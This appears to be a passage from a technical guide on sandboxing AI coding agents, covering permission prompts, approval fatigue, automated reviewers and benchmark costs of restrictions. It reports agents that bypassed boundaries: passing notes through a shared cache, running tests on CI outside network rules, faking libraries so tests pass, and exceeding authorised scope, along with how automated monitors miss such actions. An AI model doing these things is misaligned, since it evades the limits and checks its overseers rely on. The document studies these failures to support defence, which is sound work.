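A pool of ready machines, like Stripe's, hides the startup delay but costs money while the machines sit idle. It is cheaper to start each session from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of an environment that has already started. Choosing what to include is difficult, because a snapshot with every package is large and slow to load, while a small one lacks something the agent needs. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that chooses a set of small snapshots, each suited to some of the code that agents tend to write. Snapshots planned from 15,000 sample scripts cut startup time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods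 that used the same storage, and cut total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. The benefit would be smaller for a coding session that starts once and lasts an hour.

#### File synchronisation

A direct mount avoids copying files, but the host and the sandbox don't always behave as if they share one disk. Prasakis tested whether a program inside the sandbox receives a notification when someone edits a file on the host. All five sandboxes failed, including SideKernel, which Prasakis wrote. If a developer changes the room-booking form by hand, a development server inside the sandbox may keep showing the old version. Many development servers can check the files every second or so instead of waiting for a notification. This fixes the problem but uses more processor time.

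Two of the sandboxes also failed to preserve files' permission settings. A script that works on the host can then fail with "permission denied", and the developer may wrongly blame the sandbox's access rules.

#### Missing caches

A new environment has no downloaded packages or earlier build results, so its first build can be very slow. The team can include them in the image or connect a shared cache. Mounting the developer's own folder of installed libraries often fails on a Mac, because some libraries contain code compiled for macOS and the sandbox runs Linux. The sandbox should install its own copy of the libraries.

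A shared cache should be read-only for agents. A trusted job outside the sandboxes can add new packages. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a case in which agents in supposedly isolated sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and these instructions changed what the other agents did.

#### Port forwarding

If the agent starts the room-booking website inside a virtual machine, the developer's browser can't open it until something forwards the port, the numbered address at which the website accepts connections. Three of the sandboxes that Prasakis tested must be given the port before they start, so a developer who didn't plan ahead has to restart the sandbox. Docker's sandbox can add a port at any time with one command.

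SideKernel forwards every new port automatically, which is the most convenient method. Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service on the developer's machine. Docker's cloud sandboxes give each forwarded port a public web address, so before forwarding a port, the developer should check that the unfinished website contains no private data.

#### Test databases and internal services

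*External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O'Shei, 2026) raises the most serious practical objection to external sandboxes. Real projects depend on local databases and internal services. If the agent can't reach them, its tests fail, and developers are tempted to add network exceptions until little isolation is left. The objection applies to containers, virtual machines and remote development machines.

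The best remedy, as in an operating-system sandbox, is to start the database inside the environment, which the room-booking team can do easily. A company with dozens of connected services can't run them all on a laptop. Stripe's approach works better there because its devboxes belong to a test environment that is already separate from production. If a service has to stay on the developer's computer, Docker's network rules can allow a connection to only that service.

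#### Containers inside the sandbox

Many projects use Docker to build their software or run their tests. An agent in an ordinary container could do this through the host's Docker Engine, the program that creates and manages containers, but that would effectively give the agent full access to the host. Docker's sandboxes avoid this by running a second engine inside the microVM. That gives teams a good reason to choose this kind of isolation if they would otherwise have to run docker commands outside Claude Code's sandbox.

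Two gaps remain. A local MCP server runs on the host, so any container it starts runs there too. The cloud version also has a limitation that can affect debugging and checks that a service is ready.

Running virtual machines inside a virtual machine is harder. Willison asked an agent in a Claude Code cloud session to test software that needs to start virtual machines, and the session couldn't start any. The agent ran the tests on GitHub's CI machines instead, so its code ran on a computer that the session's network rules didn't cover. A team that relies on such rules should limit who can change its CI configuration.

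#### GPUs and native apps

Docker's local sandboxes can use some of the host's hardware, including supported graphics processors (GPUs), but its cloud sandboxes can't. A team that trains models needs either the local version or a remote machine with its own GPU.

Prasakis acknowledges that SideKernel can't test native Mac apps. Cursor ruled out containers for the same reason. Developers of Mac and Windows apps are usually better off with an operating-system sandbox.

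#### Editor integration

Developers will resent an isolated environment if their editor can't open it. Visual Studio Code and compatible editors can manage dev containers, whose setup the team stores in the repository. The developer edits in the usual window while the tools run inside the container. Anthropic publishes an example dev container with a firewall that allows outbound connections only to approved destinations. Remote machines can offer much the same experience over SSH, as Stripe's do.

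Storing a dev container in the repository gives everyone the same setup, but developers can still run Claude Code outside the container. To require the container, a company has to use its device management software to prevent employees from installing Claude Code elsewhere.

Small inconveniences also matter. Developers often paste a screenshot into the conversation to show the agent what is wrong with a page. In Prasakis's tests, only SideKernel allowed this, although Docker now documents an optional setting that enables it.

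### Matching the isolation to the work

A team can use different kinds of isolation for different tasks. The room-booking developers could use an operating-system sandbox for daily edits and a microVM when they review a stranger's contribution.

| Work | Suitable isolation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday edits to a trusted project, with the developer present | Operating-system sandbox | Uses the tools and caches already on the machine |
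| Mac or Windows apps | Operating-system sandbox | A Linux environment can't run them |
| Projects that build or run containers | Local microVM with its own Docker Engine | Keeps the agent away from the host's engine |
| A stranger's code | MicroVM with no host folder and no real credentials | The code may be hostile |
| Several agents on one repository | MicroVMs in clone mode, or one remote machine per task | The agents can't overwrite one another's work |
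| Trying a cheaper or local model | External sandbox, with the harness's own file tools off | Weaker models make more mistakes |
| Unattended work on a laptop | Whole agent in a container or virtual machine, with an egress allowlist | Nobody is there to catch a mistake by the file tools, MCP servers or hooks |
| Large codebases with many internal services | Prewarmed remote machines in a test environment | A laptop can't hold all the services |
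| Tasks that wait days for review | Hosted machines that save their files or full state | The work survives while the machine is off |
| GPU work | Local sandbox with GPU access, or a remote machine with its own GPU | Many hosted sandboxes have no suitable hardware |
| Office work by people who don't program | Virtual machine that the product manages | The users can't judge shell commands |

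## Interruptions and exceptions

Even a well-chosen boundary sometimes blocks work that the agent should be able to do. A test may need a service that nobody put in the inventory, or an upgrade may need a registry that the allowlist omits. Someone then has to decide whether the agent may cross the boundary, and in the simplest design the developer decides each time by answering an approval prompt.

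### The argument that more prompts can mean less oversight

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when people answer many prompts, leads to a surprising conclusion: adding prompts can make an agent less safe. The argument has four premises:

1. A prompt prevents harm only if the person reads it, understands it and refuses when necessary.
2. Nearly all prompts concern harmless actions, so people come to expect that the next one will be harmless too.
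3. As prompts accumulate, people read each one less carefully, including the rare dangerous one.
4. The most dangerous kinds of action usually trigger a prompt already, so prompting for more kinds adds many harmless requests and few dangerous ones.

If all four are true, then past some point more prompts let more dangerous actions through, because the developer gives less attention to each prompt. Suppose a harness asks only about actions that reach outside the workspace, which include 60% of the dangerous ones, and the developer refuses 17% of the dangerous requests they see. The developer then stops about 10% of all dangerous actions. If the harness asks about everything, the developer sees every dangerous request but may refuse only 5% of them, which is half as many. The 60% is made up, but the two refusal rates come from an Anthropic experiment.

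Prompts can also fail when users aren't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval. In another 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files, so fewer prompts wouldn't have helped those users much.

### What the approval rate shows

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. The company sees this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

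A high approval rate alone is almost no evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests may have been fine. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. The automated reviewer in Codex, which can't get tired, approves about 99%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that provides better evidence by measuring how often people refuse requests known to be dangerous, and whether they refuse less often as prompts accumulate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

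That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even the starting rate of 17% is very low, so most testers weren't reading carefully from the beginning. They also had nothing of their own at risk, and developers working on their own code would probably refuse more often.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests. This shows that users can push back, though it is weaker evidence than the experiment. People often reject a plan because they would rather build the feature differently, but they seldom have a reason to object to running the tests.

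In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overrate their own diligence. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many developers seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which is sensible if the prompt makes the risk visible.

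Experienced users also supervise differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt Claude while it is working also rises, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to watch and step in instead of checking each step. This suits work that a developer can undo, but it works much less well against a fast mistake, such as a mass deletion, and gets harder with several agents running at once.

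### How much sandboxing reduces prompts

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Betts and colleagues report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones.

These figures don't show that Claude Code has the better sandbox. Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff, whereas Cursor counted how often agents stopped. The starting points may also differ, because a tool has fewer prompts left to remove if its users have already approved their most common commands. Both companies were promoting their own products, and neither published the underlying counts.

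Answering 100 prompts a day at 15 seconds each takes a developer 25 minutes. An 84% reduction would leave 16 prompts, which take 4 minutes. A 40% reduction would leave 60, which take 15 minutes, if every stop is a prompt. The developer also loses concentration less often, which probably saves more time than answering fewer prompts does.

The effect on safety could be larger. Suppose one of the 100 requests would send private code to a stranger's server, and the developer carefully reads only ten prompts, chosen at random. The chance of reading the dangerous one is 10% with 100 prompts, 17% with 60, and 63% with 16. This assumes that the dangerous request still triggers a prompt and that the developer still reads ten.

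The second assumption may be too optimistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another group first wrote standing rules, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. When asked about the seven excessive actions, the first group approved 40% and the group that wrote rules approved 67%.

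The designs differed in several ways, so Yan's experiment can't show which difference caused the result. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that the rules had already dealt with anything serious. Developers may also behave differently from the participants. But fewer prompts clearly don't guarantee more careful answers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from simulations, in which cutting prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

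The same simulations included an attacker who floods the user with requests until the user approves one. This always worked without a limit on the number of requests, and about half the time with one. A harness should therefore treat a burst of requests as a reason to stop the agent.

### What developers do when prompts annoy them

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. A less drastic way to avoid prompts is to approve a group of commands at once. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the user can choose not to be asked again about any command that begins with those words. For shell commands, that choice is permanent in the project where the user made it.

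UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 files of such rules from public GitHub projects. The table gives the share of files that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking.

| Command | Share of files | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| find | 29.0% | Searching for files, and running other programs on the results |
| rm | 22.2% | Deleting files |
| curl | 21.3% | Downloading from or uploading to any web address |
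| git push | 19.7% | Publishing changes to a remote repository |
| python | 14.5% | Running any Python program |
| node | 14.4% | Running any JavaScript program |
| bash | 2.6% | Running any shell command |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything.

The study shows that thousands of projects have rules far broader than any single task requires, but it can't show how common such rules are among all developers. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the people who published theirs may be less experienced or working on hobby projects. Someone who never accepted a rule may have no file to publish, which would make broad rules look more common than they are. UpGuard also sometimes counts files as users, although one person can have many files.

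The files also don't show why someone accepted a rule, whether the agent ever used it, or whether the work took place in a sandbox or a disposable container, where permission to run Python is much less alarming. Claude Code itself proposes many of the rules, and UpGuard notes that these proposals can cover a command with any arguments, though it blames developers for preferring convenience.

Anthropic's usage data isn't limited to people who publish their settings, and it shows a worse result. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing at least one shell command. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python or Node.js that allow nearly as much.

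Cursor saw the same habit among its users and considered supporting much finer rules. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead because even a harmless-looking command such as `find` gave agents more access than intended. That was the better choice, since few developers know everything that every command can do.

### What happens after a denial

Suppose the room-booking agent runs a test that writes a temporary file outside the workspace. The operating system blocks the write, and the test fails with "permission denied". The agent can't tell from this error whether the cause is a bug, a badly configured folder or a sandbox rule. It may run the test again or change correct code.

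Before making the error messages clearer, Betts and colleagues rewrote the description of Cursor's shell tool, which the model reads before it runs anything, to explain which files, git operations and network connections the sandbox allowed and how to request more access. On Cursor's own benchmark, the sandboxed agents still repeated blocked commands. Performance improved significantly only after they introduced the new error messages, some of which recommended asking for permission. Cursor gives no numbers for the improvement.

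The description alone wasn't enough, perhaps because the model reads it long before the failure. An error message arrives when the agent is choosing its next step.

When a sandbox denies something silently, neither the agent nor the developer has a reason to request an exception. This happened when the room-booking suite skipped its browser tests. A silent denial may let a broken page reach customers, which is worse than interrupting the developer with one prompt.

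The right response also depends on the source of the refusal. If the sandbox blocks an action, the agent may just need to request a permission. If a person or a reviewer has considered the action and refused it, the agent shouldn't ask again in different words. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex distinguishes the two cases. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and instructions not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. If the reviewer times out, the agent receives a different message, because a timeout doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

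People who refuse a request seldom have a clear way to explain why. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. A developer who refuses "delete the test database" may object only to deleting that database, or may not want the agent to delete anything.

Harnesses also need a limit on repeated refusals. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code asks the user after three in a row or 20 in a session, or stops if no user is present.

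### Ways of granting an exception

| Exception | What it costs the developer | How long it lasts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | A prompt every time | One action | Approval fatigue |
| For a session | One prompt per session | Until the session ends | Later actions of the same type may be more dangerous |
| By a written rule | One decision | Until someone removes the rule | The rule is too broad, or everyone forgets it |
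| By an automated reviewer | An occasional question | One action | The reviewer misjudges the action |

If a user overrules Codex's automated reviewer, the exception covers only one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused. The reviewer still examines the retry and may refuse it again if the company's policy forbids users to approve that kind of action.

Session exceptions suit short jobs, such as an afternoon of upgrades from one registry, but are less suitable for long unattended runs. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it work until 5 a.m. A session approval given at 10 p.m. would have covered seven hours with nobody watching.

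Written rules work well for frequent, harmless needs. A rule at OpenAI (2026) lets engineers' agents run GitHub's command-line program outside the sandbox to view and list pull requests. The rule includes a justification that a colleague can read later, and it doesn't cover merging or closing pull requests.

A narrowly worded rule can have a broad effect. OpenAI recommends allowing precise commands, such as one that runs the project's "lint" script, instead of everything that begins with "python". But the project's own files define the lint script, and the agent can usually edit those files. Allowing that script to run outside the sandbox therefore allows the agent to run almost any program there. Anthropic's auto mode ignores rules for running package-manager scripts and interpreters such as Python for much the same reason.

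Enlarging the sandbox slightly is usually safer than letting a command run outside it. If the room-booking tests need to write to a neighbouring folder, the team can make that folder writable. The test command then runs without a prompt but still can't read blocked files or contact a new server.

A project shouldn't be able to grant exceptions to whoever opens it. Codex loads a project's rules only after the user trusts the project. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings can't turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission checks.

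### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a language model that answers approval requests in place of the developer. It can review the thousandth request as thoroughly as the first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review of the agent's actions. File reads and edits inside the project skip this review. For most other actions, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong one can't influence the decision, and removes the output of earlier commands, which might contain a prompt injection.

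This protection also limits what the classifier can check. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", the classifier can't look up who owns the job the agent has picked. Codex's reviewer can see command output and make read-only checks. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Both reviewers have more information than the classifier, but they may also read an attacker's text.

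The reviewers interrupt people very rarely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer refused seven of these, after which the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in the other three. At that rate, a developer left with 16 approval requests a day would see about one question every three working weeks.

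It is harder to establish how many dangerous actions they miss. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorised. That figure is based on only 52 real cases, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved, but those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

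In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in independent tests, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code deliberately vague requests, such as one to delete old test results that didn't say whose. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. They mostly had no way to know that scope, because in 132 of 143 cases the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any command output.

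Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. On the same actions, the reviewers now missed 8% to 26% and blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the jobs from the beginning with this sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger reviewing model brought no such improvement. A developer can write "delete only the recordings I created on the test server" in a few seconds, and doing so may well prevent more trouble than a better reviewer would.

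An automated reviewer is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for those who carefully check each action. One engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each command when an agent touches production systems. That seems reasonable, since the reviewer misses one dangerous action in six, and developers still need a sandbox to limit the damage.

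### How exceptions empty a sandbox

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that permanent approvals "silently widen the trusted surface". Sometimes a single rule is enough to do this. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One user had permanently allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions. Commands covered by such rules also bypass the automated reviewer, because they no longer need approval.

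More often, exceptions that are harmless separately become dangerous together. In March, a developer of a room-booking app might let the agent read the whole home folder because a tool couldn't find its settings. In May, a colleague might allow a file-sharing site so that the agent can post screenshots. The agent could then read the developer's SSH keys and upload them, although nobody approved that.

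The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of exceptions. A team that adds one permanent exception a week has 52 after a year, which makes 1,326 possible pairs. If each exception expires after 30 days, only about four are active at once, and they make six pairs, which a colleague can check in a few minutes.

Expiry works because most exceptions serve a temporary need. The team can write an end date in each rule's justification and run a weekly job that removes expired rules. Anyone who still needs the access only has to answer one more prompt.

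A review of the shared repository alone will miss many exceptions. When a developer accepts a rule at a prompt, Codex saves it in that developer's personal settings, and Claude Code's local settings files normally stay out of the repository. UpGuard suggests having Claude write a script that finds these files and flags overly broad rules. Administrators can also impose restrictions through managed settings, which users can't override.

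Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A prompt that developers have approved fifty times is annoying, and during a review the team should look for its cause instead of making the approval permanent. Often the inventory is missing a folder or domain, and adding it removes the prompt for everyone.

A rule that expires overnight can interrupt a run, so the weekly job should warn the rule's owner a few days ahead and let them renew it with a one-line reason. If the owner doesn't reply, the agent probably doesn't need the access.

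## What restrictions cost the agent's work

Approval prompts take up developers' time. Restrictions can also hinder the agent without triggering a prompt. It may fail at its task, or need more time and more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) to finish it. If the harness lets the agent request exceptions, some of those failures become interruptions instead. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so the restrictions hinder its work instead of interrupting a developer.

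Restrictions hinder an agent's work mainly by taking away access. As with Sandlock, the sandbox software itself adds very little delay. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes agents in containers under gVisor, which handles their system calls in place of the host's kernel. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

### How Boundary-Bench measures the cost

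The most detailed measurement is Boundary-Bench, which Davidovich and colleagues published in August 2026. It uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of command-line jobs such as compiling a program, recovering lost work in git or training a small model. An automatic check decides whether the agent has succeeded. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 pairs of model and harness, with three runs per task at each of three policy levels:

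- **Open access:** the agent runs as root, the Linux administrator account, with an unrestricted network and writable files.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses root, and nothing else changes.
- **Full restriction:** the agent is an ordinary user, can write only to the workspace, temporary folders and a few cache and settings folders, and can reach only 205 domains. The list is adapted from the default one for Claude Code's cloud sessions, so it includes the main package registries and code hosts.

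The operating system enforced these limits, and automatic checks before each run confirmed that they were active. Nobody told the agents about the limits, and an agent that reached one received only an ordinary error, such as a refused web request or a message that the disk was read-only.

### What the agents lost

All 12 pairs succeeded less often and cost more under full restriction. The table gives the success rate at each level and the rise in model charges from open access to full restriction.

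| Model and harness | Open access | Ordinary user | Full restriction | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 29% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 33% |
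| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4 | 60.3 | 55.1 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 31% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 16% |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 34% |

Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest drop, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. Grok 4.5's cost rose by far the most, from $46 to $123 for one pass through the 89 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, but its success rate fell by 18 points. A team that compares models only by their success with open access could therefore choose the wrong one for its sandbox.

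The loss also depends on the harness. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in Codex instead of Grok Build, it lost 13.9 points instead of 7.1, and its cost roughly doubled. They ran each task only three times, so small differences between model-harness pairs mean little.

Full restriction makes seven of the 89 tasks impossible, no matter how well the agent copes. Six require changes to protected system folders, such as installing a program in /usr/local/bin. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a site for models and datasets that isn't on the allowlist. These seven tasks account for roughly five to seven points of each pair's loss.

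A few automatic checks also rejected good work. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite correctly in the workspace, but the check looked for it only where root's programs are kept. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected the check, success on that task under full restriction rose from 0% to 81%. The table uses the original checks, so it slightly overstates the losses.

On the 82 tasks that remain possible, the average success rate was 72.5% with open access, 66.9% as an ordinary user and 65.1% under full restriction.

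### Why losing root hurt most

Losing root accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost on those 82 tasks, and the file and network limits together added the other 1.8. Four of the 12 pairs did slightly better under full restriction than as ordinary users, but differences that small could easily be chance.

This split depends partly on the order in which the benchmark adds its limits. If a task needs both root and a blocked website, losing root already makes it fail, so adding the network limit appears to have no effect. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test the network limit by itself, and alone it might well lower the score by more than 1.8 points.

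Root matters because the usual way to add a missing tool on Linux is to install it with the system's package manager, which needs root. Many of the benchmark's own solutions begin by using the package manager to install git, a compiler or a program that reads text from images.

A team can avoid many of these problems by installing the tools before the agent starts. Someone with root builds an image that contains the compilers, test tools and libraries, and the agent works in it as an ordinary user. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark for repairing vulnerable libraries, uses such a container, modelled on a commercial sandbox. The agent isn't root and can write only to the repository and a scratch folder, but each project's libraries are already installed. The container blocks GitHub, so it also includes the copies of the build tool Gradle that projects would otherwise download from there.

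The harness may also need a program installed. Liu and Han (2026) ran three harnesses offline in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and found that OpenCode tries to download a search program when it first needs one. Without that program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one model on 45 hard tasks. On a larger set, the difference was only about two points and went in opposite directions for two models. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but installing the small program in advance takes little work.

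Another option is to let the agent keep root inside a microVM, as Docker's sandboxes do. The problem is smaller on a developer's own machine, because the tools are already installed and developers don't normally work as root. The finding is therefore most useful to teams that run agents in containers.

### Agents build workarounds instead of giving up

Blocked agents seldom stopped to report the problem. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that ended unusually early with a failure rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% under full restriction, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%.

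Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on each of two tasks, 100 times with open access and 100 times under full restriction. In the first task, compiling the C compiler CompCert, the median cost nearly tripled under restriction, but the success rate stayed at about 84%. In the second, training an image classifier with the Caffe library, the median cost tripled and the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

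Workarounds accounted for 97% of the effect on cost, according to a reading of all 200 restricted runs. For example, an agent that couldn't install a tool in the normal way would build it from source or find substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a team pays for workarounds even when the run fails.

A workaround can also make tests pass when they shouldn't. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that agents unable to download a library sometimes made a fake version of it outside the code they submitted, so the tests passed in the agent's sandbox but failed in a clean container. Rerunning the tests on a fresh CI machine catches this, and many teams already do so before merging.

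Workarounds need time and memory as well as access. Anthropic found that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench was six points higher with no resource limits than with the specified amounts. Up to about three times the specification, the extra resources mainly prevented failures caused by brief peaks in use. Beyond that, they helped agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. Boundary-Bench kept the specified amounts at every policy level, so an agent that had to build a compiler got no extra memory. A team that restricts access should set generous memory and time limits, since raising them usually adds little risk.

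#### Why the denial log can mislead

Under full restriction, a third of the runs with complete logs contained at least one denied action. Network denials made up 90.5% of all denials. This seems to contradict the finding that losing root access caused most of the harm to the agent's work.

Network denials outnumber privilege denials mostly because the same run triggers them repeatedly. Runs that tried to reach a blocked website had 10.5 network denials on average, partly because package installers retry automatically, and one run had 171. Runs that lacked a privilege had only 1.4 privilege denials on average. Yet privilege denials affected slightly more tasks than network denials, 60 against 55. A team reading its own logs should therefore count the tasks each restriction affects rather than the denials.

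### Do other measurements agree?

Boundary-Bench is only one benchmark, and its developers' employer, Accomplish AI, funded the study. Terminal-Bench also has unusually demanding software requirements. One task requires installing Windows 3.11 in an emulator, and another requires compiling the game Doom for a different type of processor. Restrictions would probably hinder an agent less if it were fixing bugs in a project with its libraries already installed.

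Boundary-Bench also does not measure how much security the restrictions provide. Its allowlist includes amazonaws.com, for example, so an attacker might still be able to send data to a storage account there.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictions affected both security and the agent's work. They planted attacks in coding tasks, then switched individual restrictions on and off in up to six harnesses, all running the same model. Each restriction had its own tasks, so the rows below aren't directly comparable. The figures are percentages of automatic checks, not of whole tasks.

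| Restriction | Work completed, off and on | Attacks that succeeded, off and on |
|---|---|---|
| No network, or approved sites only | 90.9% and 66.4% | 57.1% and 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% and 35.8% | 8.3% and 0.8% |
| Limits on which files the agent can use | 81.6% and 81.9% | 95.0% and 46.9% |
| Blocked commands | 94.6% and 99.8% | 41.7% and 1.3% |

The network restriction lowered the score by 24.5 points here, far more than in Boundary-Bench. A loss of about that size was almost inevitable, because 27% of the checks for those two tasks required the network. Of the 162 checks lost, 161 needed it. The agents' local coding hardly changed; they passed 437 of the 480 checks that didn't need the network before the restriction and 436 after. Boundary-Bench's agents could still reach the main package registries, which probably explains much of why they lost less.

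File limits didn't make the agent's work worse on average, but the protection they gave ranged from complete in Codex to none in Claude Code. Blocking commands improved the work, because in some of the unrestricted runs the planted instructions made the agent copy a secret signing key into its report, which made the report invalid. Boundary-Bench contains no attacks, so it can't show this benefit.

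Other results suggest that blocking network access can do very little harm to an agent's work. *DoGBench* (2026) tested agents on writing software documentation offline. In a review of 683 runs on tasks where no agent had produced an acceptable result, 73 runs contained blocked network requests, but in only 10 of those was the agent looking for information that a correct answer needed. In most of the others, the agent was trying to install something or check its formatting.

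Blocking network access also seems to do little harm to ordinary bug fixing. With no network except the connection to the model, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code fixed 422 of 447 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. Liu and Han had left out the 45 hardest tasks, but on the bugs they did test, network access could have added at most 25 fixes.

Comparisons between open and closed networks can also exaggerate how much closing the network hurts an agent's work. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 cases. *GameLogicBench* (2026) describes the same problem in four of five setups, all of which scored higher with an open network. A company's private code normally has no published fix to find, so an agent working on it wouldn't lose this advantage. Looking up fixes probably has little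 effect on Boundary-Bench's network result, because GitHub was available even under full restriction.

### Predicting where a policy will hurt

Since the cost depends so heavily on the tasks, a team needs to know which of its own tasks a policy will affect. Davidovich and colleagues found a way to predict this without running an agent. Terminal-Bench has a reference solution for every task, a script that is known to succeed. They replayed each script under full restriction:

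- For 50 tasks, the script still worked. Agents' success on these tasks fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance, and their costs rose by 14% on average.
- For 32 tasks, the script failed, but Davidovich and colleagues could write another that obeyed the policy. Agents' success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times as high.
- For the remaining seven tasks, no permitted solution existed.

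With open access, the agents did almost equally well on the first two groups, so the 32 tasks weren't simply harder. Those 32 tasks also accounted for 83.5% of the extra failures on the 82 possible tasks. Replaying the scripts therefore predicted quite well where the policy would cause failures.

The failed scripts also show what to fix. File and privilege limits alone stopped 15 of the 32, the network limit alone stopped six, and both kinds contributed to the other 11. Some of the blocked steps were unnecessary. For example, one script failed while trying to install standard text tools it didn't need.

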